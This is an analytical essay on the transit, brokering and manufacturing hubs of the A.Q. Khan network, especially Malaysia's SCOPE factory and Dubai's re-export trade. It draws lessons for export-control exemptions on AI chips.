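# Transit, transshipment and brokering hubs in the A.Q. Khan network, and what they imply for exemptions from AI chip controls

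## What Libya ordered and what export rules covered before 2004

The A.Q. Khan network was a loose group of officials, engineers, traders and firms that bought and sold the technology for enriching uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist at its centre, first used his European contacts to supply Pakistan's own nuclear weapons programme. Between the 1980s and 2003 he and his partners sold similar equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. For the Libyan sale, the most ambitious of these, the network placed orders with workshops in several countries, moved most of the goods through Dubai and relied on middlemen who worked across borders. Some of the countries involved had no nuclear industry and only weak export laws. Their experience bears on whether a state that makes no AI chips, the processors that train and run advanced AI models, can safely stay outside the controls on them.

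### What a gas centrifuge does

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238. Less than 1 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, and power reactors generally need 3 to 5 per cent, according to the *Backgrounder on Uranium Enrichment* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Weapons typically need around 90 per cent. Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment.

A centrifuge plant feeds uranium hexafluoride gas into cylinders that spin at very high speed. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, move to the wall, and the lighter ones, which contain uranium-235, collect near the centre. The stream slightly richer in uranium-235 passes to the next machine, and the poorer stream returns to the previous one.

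A single gas centrifuge enriches very little uranium. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, put the typical throughput at milligrams of gas per second, and with a first-generation design the gas must pass through 30 to 40 stages to reach weapons level. Engineers therefore connect centrifuges in a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the quantity. Albright and Hinderstein (2005), in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, estimate that 500 centrifuges of Pakistan's first model could make about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in a year. At that rate, one bomb a year would take about 2,000 centrifuges.

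Fewer centrifuges are needed if each one spins faster. Wood and colleagues report that output rises in proportion to the length of the spinning tube but, in practice, with roughly the square of the speed at its wall, so doubling the speed gives about four times the output. The highest wall speed a tube can withstand is roughly the square root of the ratio of its material's tensile strength to its density, so designers look for materials that are both strong and light. The network sold two Pakistani models, the P1, which has an aluminium rotor, and the P2, which has a rotor of maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy. The P2 therefore spins faster and enriches more uranium per machine.

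The rotor is the spinning tube and the pieces fixed to it, such as its end caps. Most of the other parts stand still: the casing that holds a vacuum around the rotor, the base, the fixed part of the motor, the magnets that steady the tube from outside, and the pipework. An electronic converter supplies the motor with current at the right frequency. The rotor is hard to make because a small flaw can wreck it at full speed, but a competent general machine shop can make many of the stationary pieces.

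### From buying for Pakistan to selling abroad

According to Laufer (2005), *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, Khan learned centrifuge technology in the Netherlands, where he took a job in 1972 with a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. Laufer considers the contacts more important than the technical knowledge. Pakistan bought from firms that Khan already knew. It first enriched uranium in April 1978 and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s.

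Khan's sales grew out of the same channels. As Pakistan moved on to the P2, he had surplus P1 parts, and he reportedly ordered twice as many components as the Pakistani programme needed. Iran became his first major customer in 1987. Its purchases eventually included 500 P1 centrifuges, some retired from Pakistani service and some that the network had ordered under contract.

The evidence on North Korea is much thinner. Albright and Hinderstein conclude that it received at least centrifuge designs, a few sample machines and lists of possible suppliers. North Korea denied having a centrifuge programme at that time, and the dates of the transfers remain highly uncertain. Iraq also received an offer, in late 1990, but declined it because its officials suspected a sting.

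Fitzpatrick (2007), in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, describes the organisation as loosely connected suppliers and intermediaries, without the hierarchy of a state programme. At least 30 foreign companies and middlemen did business with Khan, and some of them started deals of their own. Fitzpatrick places Pakistan's involvement on a spectrum, from Khan's purchases for Pakistan's own programme, which the state authorised and paid for, to the Libyan sale, which was almost entirely private business. Leftover Pakistani stock could supply a few hundred machines to Iran, but the Libyan sale was too large for that, so the network had to organise new production outside Pakistan.

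### The Libyan order

Most of what is known about the order comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes and gave an overview of the case in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but a senior official turned him down because the country lacked the people and the industry to use it. Further talks between 1989 and 1991 led to an agreement on P1 centrifuge technology. The UN embargo of 1992 then interfered with the deal, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Libya left these early contacts out of its first account to the inspectors. Crail explains in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that they came to light after members of the network gave the IAEA information that did not match Libya's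 account.

Libya went back to the network in 1995 and this time received substantial deliveries. In 1997 it received 20 assembled P1 machines and components for 200 more. Two P2 machines arrived in September 2000. The IAEA calls the two models L-1 and L-2 in its Libyan reports. Libya then ordered 5,000 P2s, later increased to 10,000, along with the supporting equipment: stations to feed the gas in and draw it off, vacuum equipment, piping and drive systems. A precision machine workshop followed in late 2001, and large quantities of P2 parts began arriving in December 2002.

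When Libya renounced the programme in December 2003, it had received no rotating parts for its P2 order, so the components it had received for that order could not make a complete centrifuge. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (May 2004) records that inspectors who examined the P2 components in January 2004 found them still boxed.

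The IAEA's account of the P2 order is well supported. The agency compared Libya's statements with the equipment, environmental samples, interviews, and payment and shipping papers, and judged the statements "consistent" with its findings. For the 1991 agreement, for which Libya could produce few documents, the agency used the weaker phrase "not inconsistent", meaning that nothing credible contradicted Libya's account.

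A P2 has roughly 100 different components. Ten thousand machines therefore need about

10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 parts.

The figure of a million parts is rough, since it counts each component once per machine and leaves out the supporting equipment. Even so, the work was far beyond one workshop, which would need 19 years if it finished a part every ten minutes, day and night. Albright and Hinderstein think that Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years if nobody had exposed the network, and that the plant could then have supplied highly enriched uranium for roughly ten weapons a year. Making a million parts in five years would mean finishing one about every two and a half minutes.

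The variety of parts was as much of an obstacle as the number needed. A factory that machines aluminium casings does not usually make magnets or power supplies, and few firms can form a maraging-steel rotor. So the network divided the work. The know-how came from one source, according to the IAEA, while intermediaries subcontracted the manufacturing to firms in other countries. The designs were easy to transfer because they fit on compact disks. Libya later gave inspectors one disk with a full set of P1 drawings and instruction manuals, and another with similar data for the P2.

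According to Albright and Hinderstein, a workshop usually imported the metal and equipment it needed, made its own type of component and sent it to Dubai under a false end-user certificate. (The end user is whoever finally uses the goods, who may not be the buyer named on the papers.) In Dubai the network repackaged the goods and shipped them to Libya. Early information pointed to about half a dozen key workshops, each chosen by the network for the kind of part it could make. One of them, a general engineering factory in Malaysia called Scomi Precision Engineering, made stationary aluminium parts. In August 2004 the IAEA added, in a report with the same title as its May report, that the network had obtained bases, drive motors, converters and magnets through foreign suppliers. In 2008 it listed 13 countries from which components and equipment came, including Germany, Japan, Singapore, Spain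 and Liechtenstein.

Foreign experts taught Libyans subjects such as welding, gas handling, quality control and computerised machining at locations in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Libya told the IAEA that it received no practical training in assembling or running a centrifuge. It was buying a finished plant, which the network would assemble and keep running. Fitzpatrick points out that this arrangement would have kept Libya dependent on Khan's advice for years.

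Many of the suppliers did not know what they were helping to build. A firm that made one part out of a hundred, for a buyer in Dubai with a plausible story, had little evidence of what the part was really for.

### Terms for moving and selling goods

A hub is a state that is not the end user but whose territory a procurement network uses for manufacturing, shipping or deal-making. Activities in a hub can take several legal forms, which export laws treat differently.

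| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use item | A good with ordinary industrial uses and also weapons or otherwise controlled uses | Pakistan tried to buy precision lathes in Europe in 1981–82 to make metal parts for nuclear weapons, Fitzpatrick reports. |
| Transit | Passage through a state's territory on the way to another state, without entering its market | In April 2003, by Laufer's account, German authorities intercepted a ship in the Suez Canal with aluminium tubing for North Korea. For Egypt, that cargo was in transit. |
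| Transshipment | Unloading goods in an intermediate state and loading them onto another carrier | The German trader Alfred Hempel sent Norwegian heavy water, a material for certain reactors, to India in 1983 through Switzerland and Dubai. Fitzpatrick cites it as a case of multiple transshipment points. |
| Re-export | Export of goods that were earlier imported from another state | Two members of the network in South Africa used forged order forms to import German flow meters and other equipment, then exported the goods to Dubai for Pakistan, according to court documents that Fitzpatrick cites. |
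| Brokering | Arranging a sale between other parties, often without the goods entering the broker's own state | An intermediary arranged Libya's purchase of a uranium conversion plant from a Japanese company in the 1980s, the IAEA found. |
| Free zone | An area where traders can land, store and re-export goods under lighter customs rules | Shipments through Dubai's free zone still faced few meaningful controls in 2005, according to Albright and Hinderstein. |
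| Catch-all control | A rule that requires a licence for goods on no control list when the exporter knows or suspects a prohibited use | A half-finished metal tube may be on no list. Under a catch-all rule, an exporter who knows that a secret enrichment plant will finish it needs a licence all the same. |

A single shipment can involve several of these activities. A government that licenses only exports of goods made in its own country has no say over goods made elsewhere that change ships in its port. A broker who works entirely by telephone may never present customs officers with goods to inspect.

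### What the rules covered

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection that tracks nuclear material. The IAEA reported that Libya had failed to declare imports of uranium compounds, experiments with uranium, and design information for facilities, including a pilot centrifuge plant. Its list did not include purchases of centrifuge parts. Libya has since confirmed that it sought nuclear weapons, which the treaty forbids, but inspectors had no material to account for in a warehouse that held centrifuge casings and no uranium.

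The gap was a particular problem for centrifuges. Wood and colleagues stress that safeguards exist to detect misuse in time for governments to react, and that a secret centrifuge plant is very hard to detect. It draws about as much power per square metre as a food-service building, leaks almost no gas and looks like any other industrial facility. Watching the trade in parts was therefore one of the better ways to notice a programme early.

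Article III(2) of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars parties from providing equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing fissile material to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. Many centrifuge parts fit that description. But the article contains no list of goods, and it does not explicitly require governments to license private exporters, monitor transit cargo or regulate brokers. Each government largely decided for itself how to comply, and could hardly do so if it did not recognise centrifuge parts.

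The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA introduced in 1997 after inspectors had missed Iraq's secret programme, went further. States that adopt it give inspectors wider access and report their exports of specialised nuclear equipment. It bound only states that brought it into force, and many were slow to do so. Switzerland's, where some of the network's leaders lived, took effect on 1 February 2005, according to the IAEA's safeguards statement for 2004. Albright and Hinderstein also doubt that the protocol would have caught the network, because smugglers conceal what a part is for and the exporting state therefore has nothing accurate to report. They would have preferred reports on dual-use goods, which exporters are more likely to send under a licence, even if the stated end use is false.

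The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a voluntary group of supplier states, sets guidelines for licensing exports and lists the nuclear and dual-use goods that need a licence. Members apply the guidelines through their own national laws. The guidelines are not based on a treaty, and states outside the group have no obligation to follow them. The group did not decide until May 2004 that every member should have a catch-all control, although the United States and many others already had one. Buyers had long worked around the lists by ordering unfinished pieces or goods just below the controlled specification. Peter Griffin, a British engineer who supplied Khan for 25 years, boasted that his shipments complied with the controls in force at the time, according to Fitzpatrick.

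A state with no nuclear industry had little or no nuclear material, so safeguards inspectors had hardly any reason to visit. If it was also outside the NSG, it took no part in the meetings where members compared notes on suspicious buyers, because nobody regarded it as a nuclear supplier. Malaysia was such a state, and Albright and Hinderstein argue that the network looked for places like it, with capable factories eager for orders and officials who knew little about nuclear technology. International law placed no general duty on these governments to run export controls that would stop centrifuge parts. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 created that duty in April 2004, six months after centrifuge parts bound for Libya were seized from the ship *BBC China*.

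## Malaysia: centrifuge parts from a general engineering factory

Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, was a small machining firm in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. It belonged to Scomi Group, a listed company that served the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 officials at the Italian port of Taranto took five containers of centrifuge parts off the *BBC China*, and the wooden boxes inside bore SCOPE's logo. The CIA and Britain's MI6 reported the matter to the Malaysian police on 10 November. The Inspector General of Police (2004) published the results of the investigation in a press release the following February.

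That press release is the main public account of the factory. It relies heavily on what SCOPE's staff told the police and on statements by B.S.A. Tahir, the Dubai businessman who arranged the order. It ends with an argument that the company did nothing illegal. Much of this can be checked against a Swiss criminal judgment and the papers of SCOPE's metal supplier.

### From a plan in Turkey to a factory in Shah Alam

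In 2001, Tahir first planned to make the components in Turkey with Gunas Jireh, a Turkish supplier who had once worked for Siemens. He dropped the idea and offered SCOPE a business plan for making oil and gas components. The police do not explain why. Malaysia, unlike Turkey, did not belong to the NSG, but its weaker rules are probably only part of the explanation, because the network kept using Turkish workshops for motors and power supplies.

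In *Exploring the use of 'third countries' in proliferation networks*, Salisbury (2018) compares Khan's use of Malaysia with later Iranian and North Korean dealings there. He argues that a country's level of development and the network's personal connections are often as important as lax regulation. Both mattered in Khan's case. Tahir had married a Malaysian in 1998 and was a permanent resident. As for development, SCOPE's factory manager told reporters that up to 30 other Malaysian companies could have made the same parts, according to the Taipei Times.

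Until 2001, SCOPE was a company called Prisma Wibawa, which had no production facility. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported after a press visit in February 2004 that the factory had opened in 2001 specifically to supply Gulf Technical Industries, a company in Dubai. The contract was worth about RM13 million (US$3.4 million) and made up 80 per cent of the factory's first-year turnover. SCOPE had about 30 permanent staff. The manager said 15 contractors had done the work for Dubai and left when it was finished.

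Peter Griffin, the British engineer who had long supplied Khan, seems to have helped choose the equipment. Police found a note dated 10 March 2001, allegedly signed by him, that recommended a Cincinnati Hawk 150 machining centre, and the factory later installed one. Tahir considered Griffin for the job of technical consultant but found him unsuitable. Instead, he sent Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whose father, Friedrich, had dealt with Khan for decades.

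Tinner bought the main machines through his father and through Traco, his brother Marco's Swiss company. The machines included computer-controlled lathes and a machining centre from Britain, and another lathe from France. Local agents supplied a band saw and a tool grinder from Taiwan. This was ordinary equipment for a precision workshop. When reporters toured the factory in 2004, workers were using the machine tools to make car parts and industrial tubing.

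### Urs Tinner's work at the factory

Tinner began working full-time in April 2002, according to the police. Staff told them that he took back the drawing of each component once the part was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets. Many also said that he erased the technical drawings from the factory's computer. He left in October 2003, the month of the seizure at Taranto, leaving behind a 1948 Swiss manual lathe that nobody had ever used. He reportedly took his own personnel file and the hard disk of the computer he had used.

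The staff accepted the explanation for guarding the drawings, and a customer may well have commercial reasons to do that. Removing a personnel file is much harder to explain on commercial grounds. After Tinner left, the factory no longer had the best evidence of what it had been making.

*Pakistani Said to Have Given Libya Uranium* (Bonner and Smith, 2004) reported that Marco Tinner stated by e-mail, on the day the police published their findings, that his brother Urs had not known the end user or purpose of the goods. Eight years later, Switzerland's Federal Criminal Court convicted both brothers and their father of promoting the manufacture of nuclear weapons. Its judgment, *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (Bundesstrafgericht, 2012), contains several versions of Urs Tinner's story.

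He told German investigators that at first he did not recognise the parts and drawings Tahir gave him in Dubai. He later learned that "P1" was a type of gas centrifuge and assumed the machines would go to Pakistan. He said Tahir did not tell him they were for Libya until shortly before the seizure. He told Swiss investigators that he recognised the nuclear connection only after returning to Dubai from Malaysia. The judges called his Swiss testimony very evasive compared with what he had told the Germans.

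They also had the minutes of an October 1998 meeting attended by Khan, Tahir, Friedrich Tinner and Urs Tinner. The participants discussed buying equipment that could make all the parts for 2,000 machines a year. Friedrich Tinner conceded that "machines" probably meant centrifuges. The judges had no doubt that all three Tinners acted intentionally, particularly since the Tinners knew that Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons that May.

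Two of the charges concern Malaysia. The Tinners admitted to equipping SCOPE to mass-produce centrifuge parts, and to making P2 parts there, buying the raw material, and shipping goods to Dubai. These admissions are weaker evidence than a verdict after a full trial, because the convictions came from a plea bargain, in which the judges checked an agreed set of charges against the files, and the Swiss government had earlier destroyed much of the evidence. Still, the admissions match the Malaysian police's account of the machines, the parts and the route.

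Urs Tinner received a 50-month sentence. Albright and Rietz note in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that he had already spent that long in custody.

### What SCOPE made

The police wrote that SCOPE's records showed 14 types of component, but gave the number as 12 elsewhere in the same document. The company sent them to Aryash Trading Company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The police found no document connecting SCOPE with a delivery to Libya.

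One packing list does not fit this account. It is dated 1 August 2002, four months before the first of the four shipments, and is addressed to Gulf Technical Industries. On Tinner's instructions, the goods went instead to the Desert Electrical Equipment Factory, also in Dubai, which according to the Swiss judgment was a workshop the network had founded for training. Either SCOPE made an earlier delivery that the police did not count, or someone misdated the list.

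The best record of SCOPE's output is the list of parts from the five containers. The last column below shows each quantity divided by the number of casings.

| Part | Number seized | Number per casing |
|---|---|---|
| Casing | 2,208 | 1.0 |
| Molecular pump | 2,208 | 1.0 |
| Crash ring | 2,208 | 1.0 |
| Top end | 1,680 | 0.8 |
| Stationary tube | 1,056 | 0.5 |
| Top spacer | 608 | 0.3 |
| Clamp holder | 400 | 0.2 |
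| Flange | 4,525 | 2.0 |
| Positioner | 10,549 | 4.8 |
| **Total** | **25,442** | |

Each centrifuge has one outer casing, so the containers held casings for 2,208 machines, a little over a fifth of Libya's final order. The molecular pump is a grooved sleeve that helps keep gas out of the vacuum around the rotor. None of these parts spins, and the police stressed that SCOPE made no rotating components and did not know how to make them.

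Albright and Hinderstein estimate that SCOPE was the source of 15 per cent of the components destined for Libya. They do not explain how they reached this figure, but it is roughly what we would expect if SCOPE was to supply 14 of the roughly 100 parts in each machine. The estimate is a share of the number of parts, so a simple flange counts as much as a rotor tube. CIA director George Tenet had described SCOPE as one of the largest plants serving the network, and the Malaysian authorities called such claims exaggerated. About half a dozen key workshops were involved, so 15 per cent would be close to an even share.

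### The aluminium from Singapore

SCOPE bought its metal from Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore subsidiary of a German metal supplier. The police counted 300 tonnes of round aluminium bars and tubes in two common grades, 6061 and 6082. They wrote that these materials were not controlled, so the purchase gave the staff no reason for concern.

In 2004 the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), the Washington research group that Albright headed, obtained hundreds of Bikar Metal Asia's papers. ISIS's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) reproduces a few of them, including a June 2002 invoice addressed to Tinner at SCOPE. Much of the invoice is for P2 "preforms", partly machined tubes or rods that a workshop then cuts to their final shape. It also includes tubes of a stronger alloy, 7075, for the rotors of P1 centrifuges.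 ISIS notes that such tubes are on nuclear-related dual-use lists and usually need an export licence.

The two kinds of aluminium differ in strength, and a P1 rotor needs the stronger kind, although the weaker is adequate for a casing. The NSG's dual-use list covers aluminium tubes and solid cylinders more than 75 millimetres across if the alloy can reach a tensile strength of 460 megapascals. Alloy 7075 can comfortably exceed that, while 6061 and 6082 normally reach little more than 300.

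The police were right about the grades they named, but they left out the one that mattered most to export controls. They also left out a second Malaysian workshop, near SCOPE, which according to ISIS made the P1 rotor tubes. If ISIS is right, Malaysian companies made more than stationary parts for the network, even though SCOPE itself did not.

Other papers in the ISIS collection suggest that SCOPE was more than a jobbing workshop that filled one order. In November 2001 its predecessor, Prisma Wibawa, bought preforms for P2 motor housings and had them delivered to a workshop in Switzerland. Tinner was already the contact, five months before he began full-time work, according to the police. A Malaysian company was therefore buying metal for another part of the network's production, and that metal did not need to pass through Malaysia.

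Tinner was particular about quality. In early March 2002, at his request, SCOPE sent Bikar Metal Asia drawings of 15 tubes, many of them defective. Bikar then asked its own broker in Switzerland for a discount because about 20 per cent of the tubes were poor. The metal had come from a Russian company. Tinner has since said he falsified some centrifuge components, but ISIS thinks his complaints make sabotage at that stage unlikely.

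The papers also allow a rough check on the size of the job. One delivery note describes tubes 2,300 millimetres long, with an outer diameter of 212 millimetres and an inner diameter of 168. SCOPE made two P2 casings from each. Taking the density of aluminium as 2,700 kilograms per cubic metre, one tube weighs

π/4 × (0.212² − 0.168²) × 2.3 × 2,700 ≈ 82 kg.

The casings seized at Taranto would have used about 90 tonnes of tube. Casings for Libya's first order of 5,000 centrifuges would need about 200 tonnes, and casings for the full order of 10,000 would need over 400. The 300 tonnes in the police report could therefore have covered the first order, with some metal left for smaller parts, but not the full order. SCOPE may have made considerably fewer parts than the 15 per cent estimate implies, unless the network bought more metal than the police counted.

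The Singapore company Bikar Metal Asia acted as a trader, buying from suppliers and brokers in Europe and Russia and selling to a customer in neighbouring Malaysia. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia belonged to the NSG. An NSG member should have required a licence to export 7075 tube of the listed size, but ISIS does not report whether anyone applied for one. ISIS describes communication between the buyers and suppliers as relatively open.

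### Testing the police's legal defence

The police concluded that SCOPE had not violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Additional Protocol or Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Act. They based this on several claims, some much stronger than others.

Article III(2) of the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers specially designed equipment as well as nuclear material, so they were wrong to write that the treaty has no control over equipment such as centrifuge components. But a company can hardly break the treaty, because the treaty's obligations fall on governments. The Bundesstrafgericht similarly observed that Article II is addressed to states, not individuals. A better question is whether Malaysia met its obligations when centrifuge parts left the country without any safeguards condition. Its government could say that it did not know what the parts were, but it had no system for finding out.

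Malaysia had not signed the Additional Protocol and so had no duties under it. The police also said that the seized goods did not violate the protocol because they were basic components, not complete centrifuges. The protocol's list of reportable equipment, however, includes individual centrifuge components that are especially designed or prepared for that use. The stationary components on the list include housings and molecular pumps, and the containers held 2,208 of each.

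The police cited only one Malaysian law, the Atomic Energy Licensing Act, which they said had no provision to control such components. They may well have been right about that act, but it was not the only law that applied to exports. SCOPE's spokeswoman told reporters that "sensitive items" required an export permit and that the company had not sought one because nothing seemed out of the ordinary. The police did not examine whether this requirement covered the components. Malaysia did not adopt comprehensive export controls until the Strategic Trade Act of 2010.

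The claim that the parts were unrecognisable matters most, because any government controlling dual-use goods faces the same difficulty. Police showed photographs of the parts to the Atomic Energy Licensing Board, Malaysia's nuclear regulator, and to the national nuclear research institute. Experts at both found it hard to confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. "These parts could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components," the board wrote. It added that it could not identify the device without seeing a significant portion of the assembly.

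American and European officials were much more confident, telling reporters that the parts were highly sophisticated and had few uses outside enrichment. Horst Pütter, a Urenco specialist, examined equipment that Libya had given up and ruled out any purpose except high enrichment for nuclear weapons.

Pütter, however, had far more to examine: kits for 200 P1 centrifuges, 20,000 separate P2 parts and plans for the plant that police had seized in South Africa. He also worked for a company that builds centrifuges. But the Swiss judges could not give his findings the status of an expert opinion, because they found no sign in the files that he had been formally sworn in as an expert.

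I would not expect a regulator to identify a polished aluminium ring from a photograph, so the board's answer was reasonable in that respect. But an inspection might still have helped. An inspector at the factory could have measured the parts, counted each type and asked for the drawings. Someone with a description of a P2 casing could then have compared it with what the inspector found. Malaysia had no enrichment plant where its own experts could have learned what such a casing looked like.

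Finally, the police pointed to Europe's role. They noted that most members of the network came from countries that had signed the Additional Protocol and belonged to the NSG, and argued that Bikar Metal should have told Germany and the IAEA if the metal was controlled. The argument has some merit, since a Swiss engineer ran the work, his family supplied machines and a German-owned company supplied the metal. Switzerland eventually convicted the Tinners for what they had done in Malaysia as well as at home.

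But Germany, which signed its protocol in 1998, as the police noted, did not bring it into force until 30 April 2004, and Switzerland did so even later. Neither protocol was in force while SCOPE was shipping parts. European licensing officers also had no opportunity to inspect the finished casings, which left from Malaysia. Europe may have been partly responsible for the metal and machines, but Malaysia was responsible for the export of the parts.

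### The owners, the sanctions and how they ended

The investigation was awkward because the biggest shareholder in Scomi Group, which owned SCOPE, was Kamaluddin Abdullah, the son of the prime minister, Abdullah Ahmad Badawi. The prime minister told the police to investigate "without fear or favour". The same day, two weeks before the police published their findings, he described the parts as "generic". The police then cleared SCOPE's management, saying it had been misled and had considered the order legitimate.

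None of this proves that anyone interfered. The police published the names of the people involved, the customers in Dubai and the details of the machines, and much of that has proved accurate. A year later, Albright and Hinderstein also thought that SCOPE's owners seemed unaware of the network's activities. But the police reported to the father of a major shareholder, so they were badly placed to clear the company convincingly, and they argued its case at length in their report.

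The US State Department's *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009) named Shah Hakim Shahnazim Zain, Scomi Group's chief executive, and Shamsul Bahrin bin Rukiban, who had handled aluminium purchases for SCOPE alongside Tinner. The department determined that both had contributed "materially and with requisite knowledge", through exports, to another state's effort to obtain nuclear explosives or nuclear material outside safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with the police finding that SCOPE's management knew nothing.

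The sanctions were fairly mild. US agencies could not buy from either man, the Export-Import Bank could not finance American exports to them, and for two years the United States would not import their goods. The State Department froze the property of ten other members of the network but not the two men's, and it did not sanction SCOPE or Scomi Group. Its announcement, *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009), listed Malaysia among the governments that had worked closely with the United States to shut the network down.

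The State Department lifted its sanctions on Zain on 18 July 2011. Its notice, *Lifting of Sanctions on Person Associated With the A.Q. Khan Nuclear Procurement* (2011), gave no reason and did not mention Rukiban. The department published no evidence when it imposed the sanctions or when it lifted them, so there is no way to tell whether it had changed its mind about what Zain knew. Albright and Rietz report that nobody ever prosecuted the directors or employees of SCOPE and Scomi Group, or the man who then headed Bikar Metal Asia.

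### What a licensing officer could have noticed

Even if Malaysia had had a catch-all control in 2002, the officer administering it might never have heard of SCOPE. Such a rule usually depends on what the exporter knows or suspects, and SCOPE had arranged its business so that it would learn very little. Its spokeswoman said Gulf Technical Industries never told the company what the parts were for, and SCOPE never asked. The company did not check its customers' backgrounds and relied instead on a contract clause that indemnified it against illegal activity. Even after the seizure, she said SCOPE would have no reason to turn down a similar order.

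A rule that depends only on the exporter's knowledge therefore gives a company a reason not to ask questions. Some catch-all laws, including the European Union's rules of 2000, also let the authorities notify an exporter that a particular shipment needs a licence. With that power and some help from customs, a Malaysian officer could have examined the order on the government's own initiative.

The papers alone would have given an officer reason to question the shipments. The customer in the contract was Gulf Technical Industries, but the four recorded shipments went to Aryash Trading Company, and Tinner had redirected at least one consignment to a third firm. No document identified the oil company or any other end user. The equal numbers of casings, pumps and rings also suggest parts for one kind of machine, and an officer could have asked what machine the oil industry needed in the thousands.

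A visit to the factory would have revealed more. The factory existed because of this one order. The customer's middleman had recommended a foreign consultant, who controlled the drawings and took them back when each part was done. The factory's purchase records included the 7075 tube, which an officer with a copy of the NSG list could have identified without knowing anything about centrifuges.

Each of these facts could have an innocent explanation. Dubai has many trading companies and oil-industry customers, and a new factory may well start with one big client. Together the facts would not have proved that the parts were for a centrifuge, but I think they would have justified holding a shipment until the buyer named the end user and supplied drawings. The network used false end-user certificates, so an officer who asked only for a signed statement would probably have received a false one.

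Checking the names would have been more useful. The New Straits Times, a Malaysian newspaper, quoted intelligence sources who identified Khan's old supplier Griffin as the owner of Gulf Technical Industries. Bonner and Smith reported that a Swiss company where Friedrich Tinner was export manager had come under scrutiny in the 1970s for shipping sensitive goods to Pakistan. Malaysia might have learned about both histories by asking the British and Swiss authorities. It had no chance to hear about them at NSG meetings.

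Even then, the officer might not have got a full answer. The Tinners signed a contract with a CIA front company on 18 June 2003, according to Albright and Rietz. SCOPE's last shipment left for Dubai in August, and the Americans did not approach the Malaysian police until November. During those months, a foreign intelligence service held the best information about the factory, and Malaysian customs could not act on it.

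Even without intelligence reports, Malaysia could have required exporters to keep the drawings of anything they made to a customer's design, along with the name of the end user. Tinner could still have taken the hard disk, but SCOPE's managers would have had a legal reason to stop him or report it missing.

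## Dubai: storage, relabelling and re-export

SCOPE's export papers all traced its shipments only as far as Dubai. The Malaysian police cleared the company partly because no document connected it with a delivery to Libya. Other suppliers were in a similar position, because the network had most of its goods sent to Dubai, stored them there for a while and shipped them on under new papers. Albright and Hinderstein describe the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the federation that includes Dubai, as the main transshipment point for much of Libya's equipment.

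### How a stop in Dubai hid the customer

Dubai has a large port at Jebel Ali with a free zone beside it. Gary Milhollin and Kelly Motz, who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research and advocacy group, described the trade there in *Nukes ‘R’ Us*, a 2004 opinion article in The New York Times. According to the article, Dubai's customs agency boasted that traders could re-export goods "without any hassles". Milhollin and Motz also counted 264 firms from Iran and 44 from states such as Syria and North Korea. They wanted Washington to put pressure on Dubai, even if that meant losing arms sales, and chose their examples to support that case.

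Going through Dubai could keep Libya's name off SCOPE's export declaration, the bill of lading (the carrier's receipt, which names the sender and receiver of the goods) and the payment, all of which would have shown it in a direct sale from Malaysia to Libya.

The factory's customer was now a trading company in Dubai. Such companies were easy to set up. A foreigner could own one outright in the free zone, but generally needed a local partner with a majority share elsewhere in the emirate. The factory could truthfully name the company as its customer, and an official who checked would find that it existed.

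When the goods arrived, the trading company could store them in a warehouse for as long as it liked, repack them and hand them to another carrier. The new bill of lading listed a Dubai firm as the sender and did not have to name the factory. Customs officers had little reason to inspect the boxes, since no import duty is owed on goods that only pass through a free zone.

Customers could also pay in cash. Banknotes handed over in a private flat are much harder to trace than a bank transfer, because the banks at both ends keep records that investigators can request years later.

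The arrangement was vulnerable in Dubai, the one place where an official could have compared the goods' incoming and outgoing papers and so connected Malaysia with Libya. But the UAE had no comprehensive export-control law until 2007, and nobody there seems to have had the job of comparing them.

The free zone probably mattered less than this relaxed attitude to re-exports. SCOPE's packing list gives post-office boxes as its customers' addresses, which is normal for companies in Dubai and does not show that either firm was in the zone. Smugglers had also moved nuclear goods through Dubai before the zone opened in 1985.

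### Heavy water for India

In 1982 the German trader Alfred Hempel sent 70 tons of heavy water from Sinochem, a Chinese state company, to Dubai. Heavy water slows neutrons in reactors that run on natural uranium, and these reactors can produce plutonium for weapons. Milhollin and Motz write that the shipping labels were changed in Dubai, and that 60 tons then went to India and 10 to Argentina. Heavy water looks like ordinary water, so it needed little disguise beyond the new labels.

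The Norwegian heavy water that Hempel moved in 1983 belonged to the same trade. Milhollin and Motz put that consignment at 15 tons and add 6.7 tons from the Soviet Union. Another 12 Soviet tons followed in 1985 and 1986, and India used them to start its Dhruva reactor, which makes plutonium for bombs. India's total was therefore

60 + 15 + 6.7 + 12 = 93.7 tons.

These details come from German and Norwegian government audits, so they are the best-supported part of the article. No court convicted Hempel, who died in 1989.

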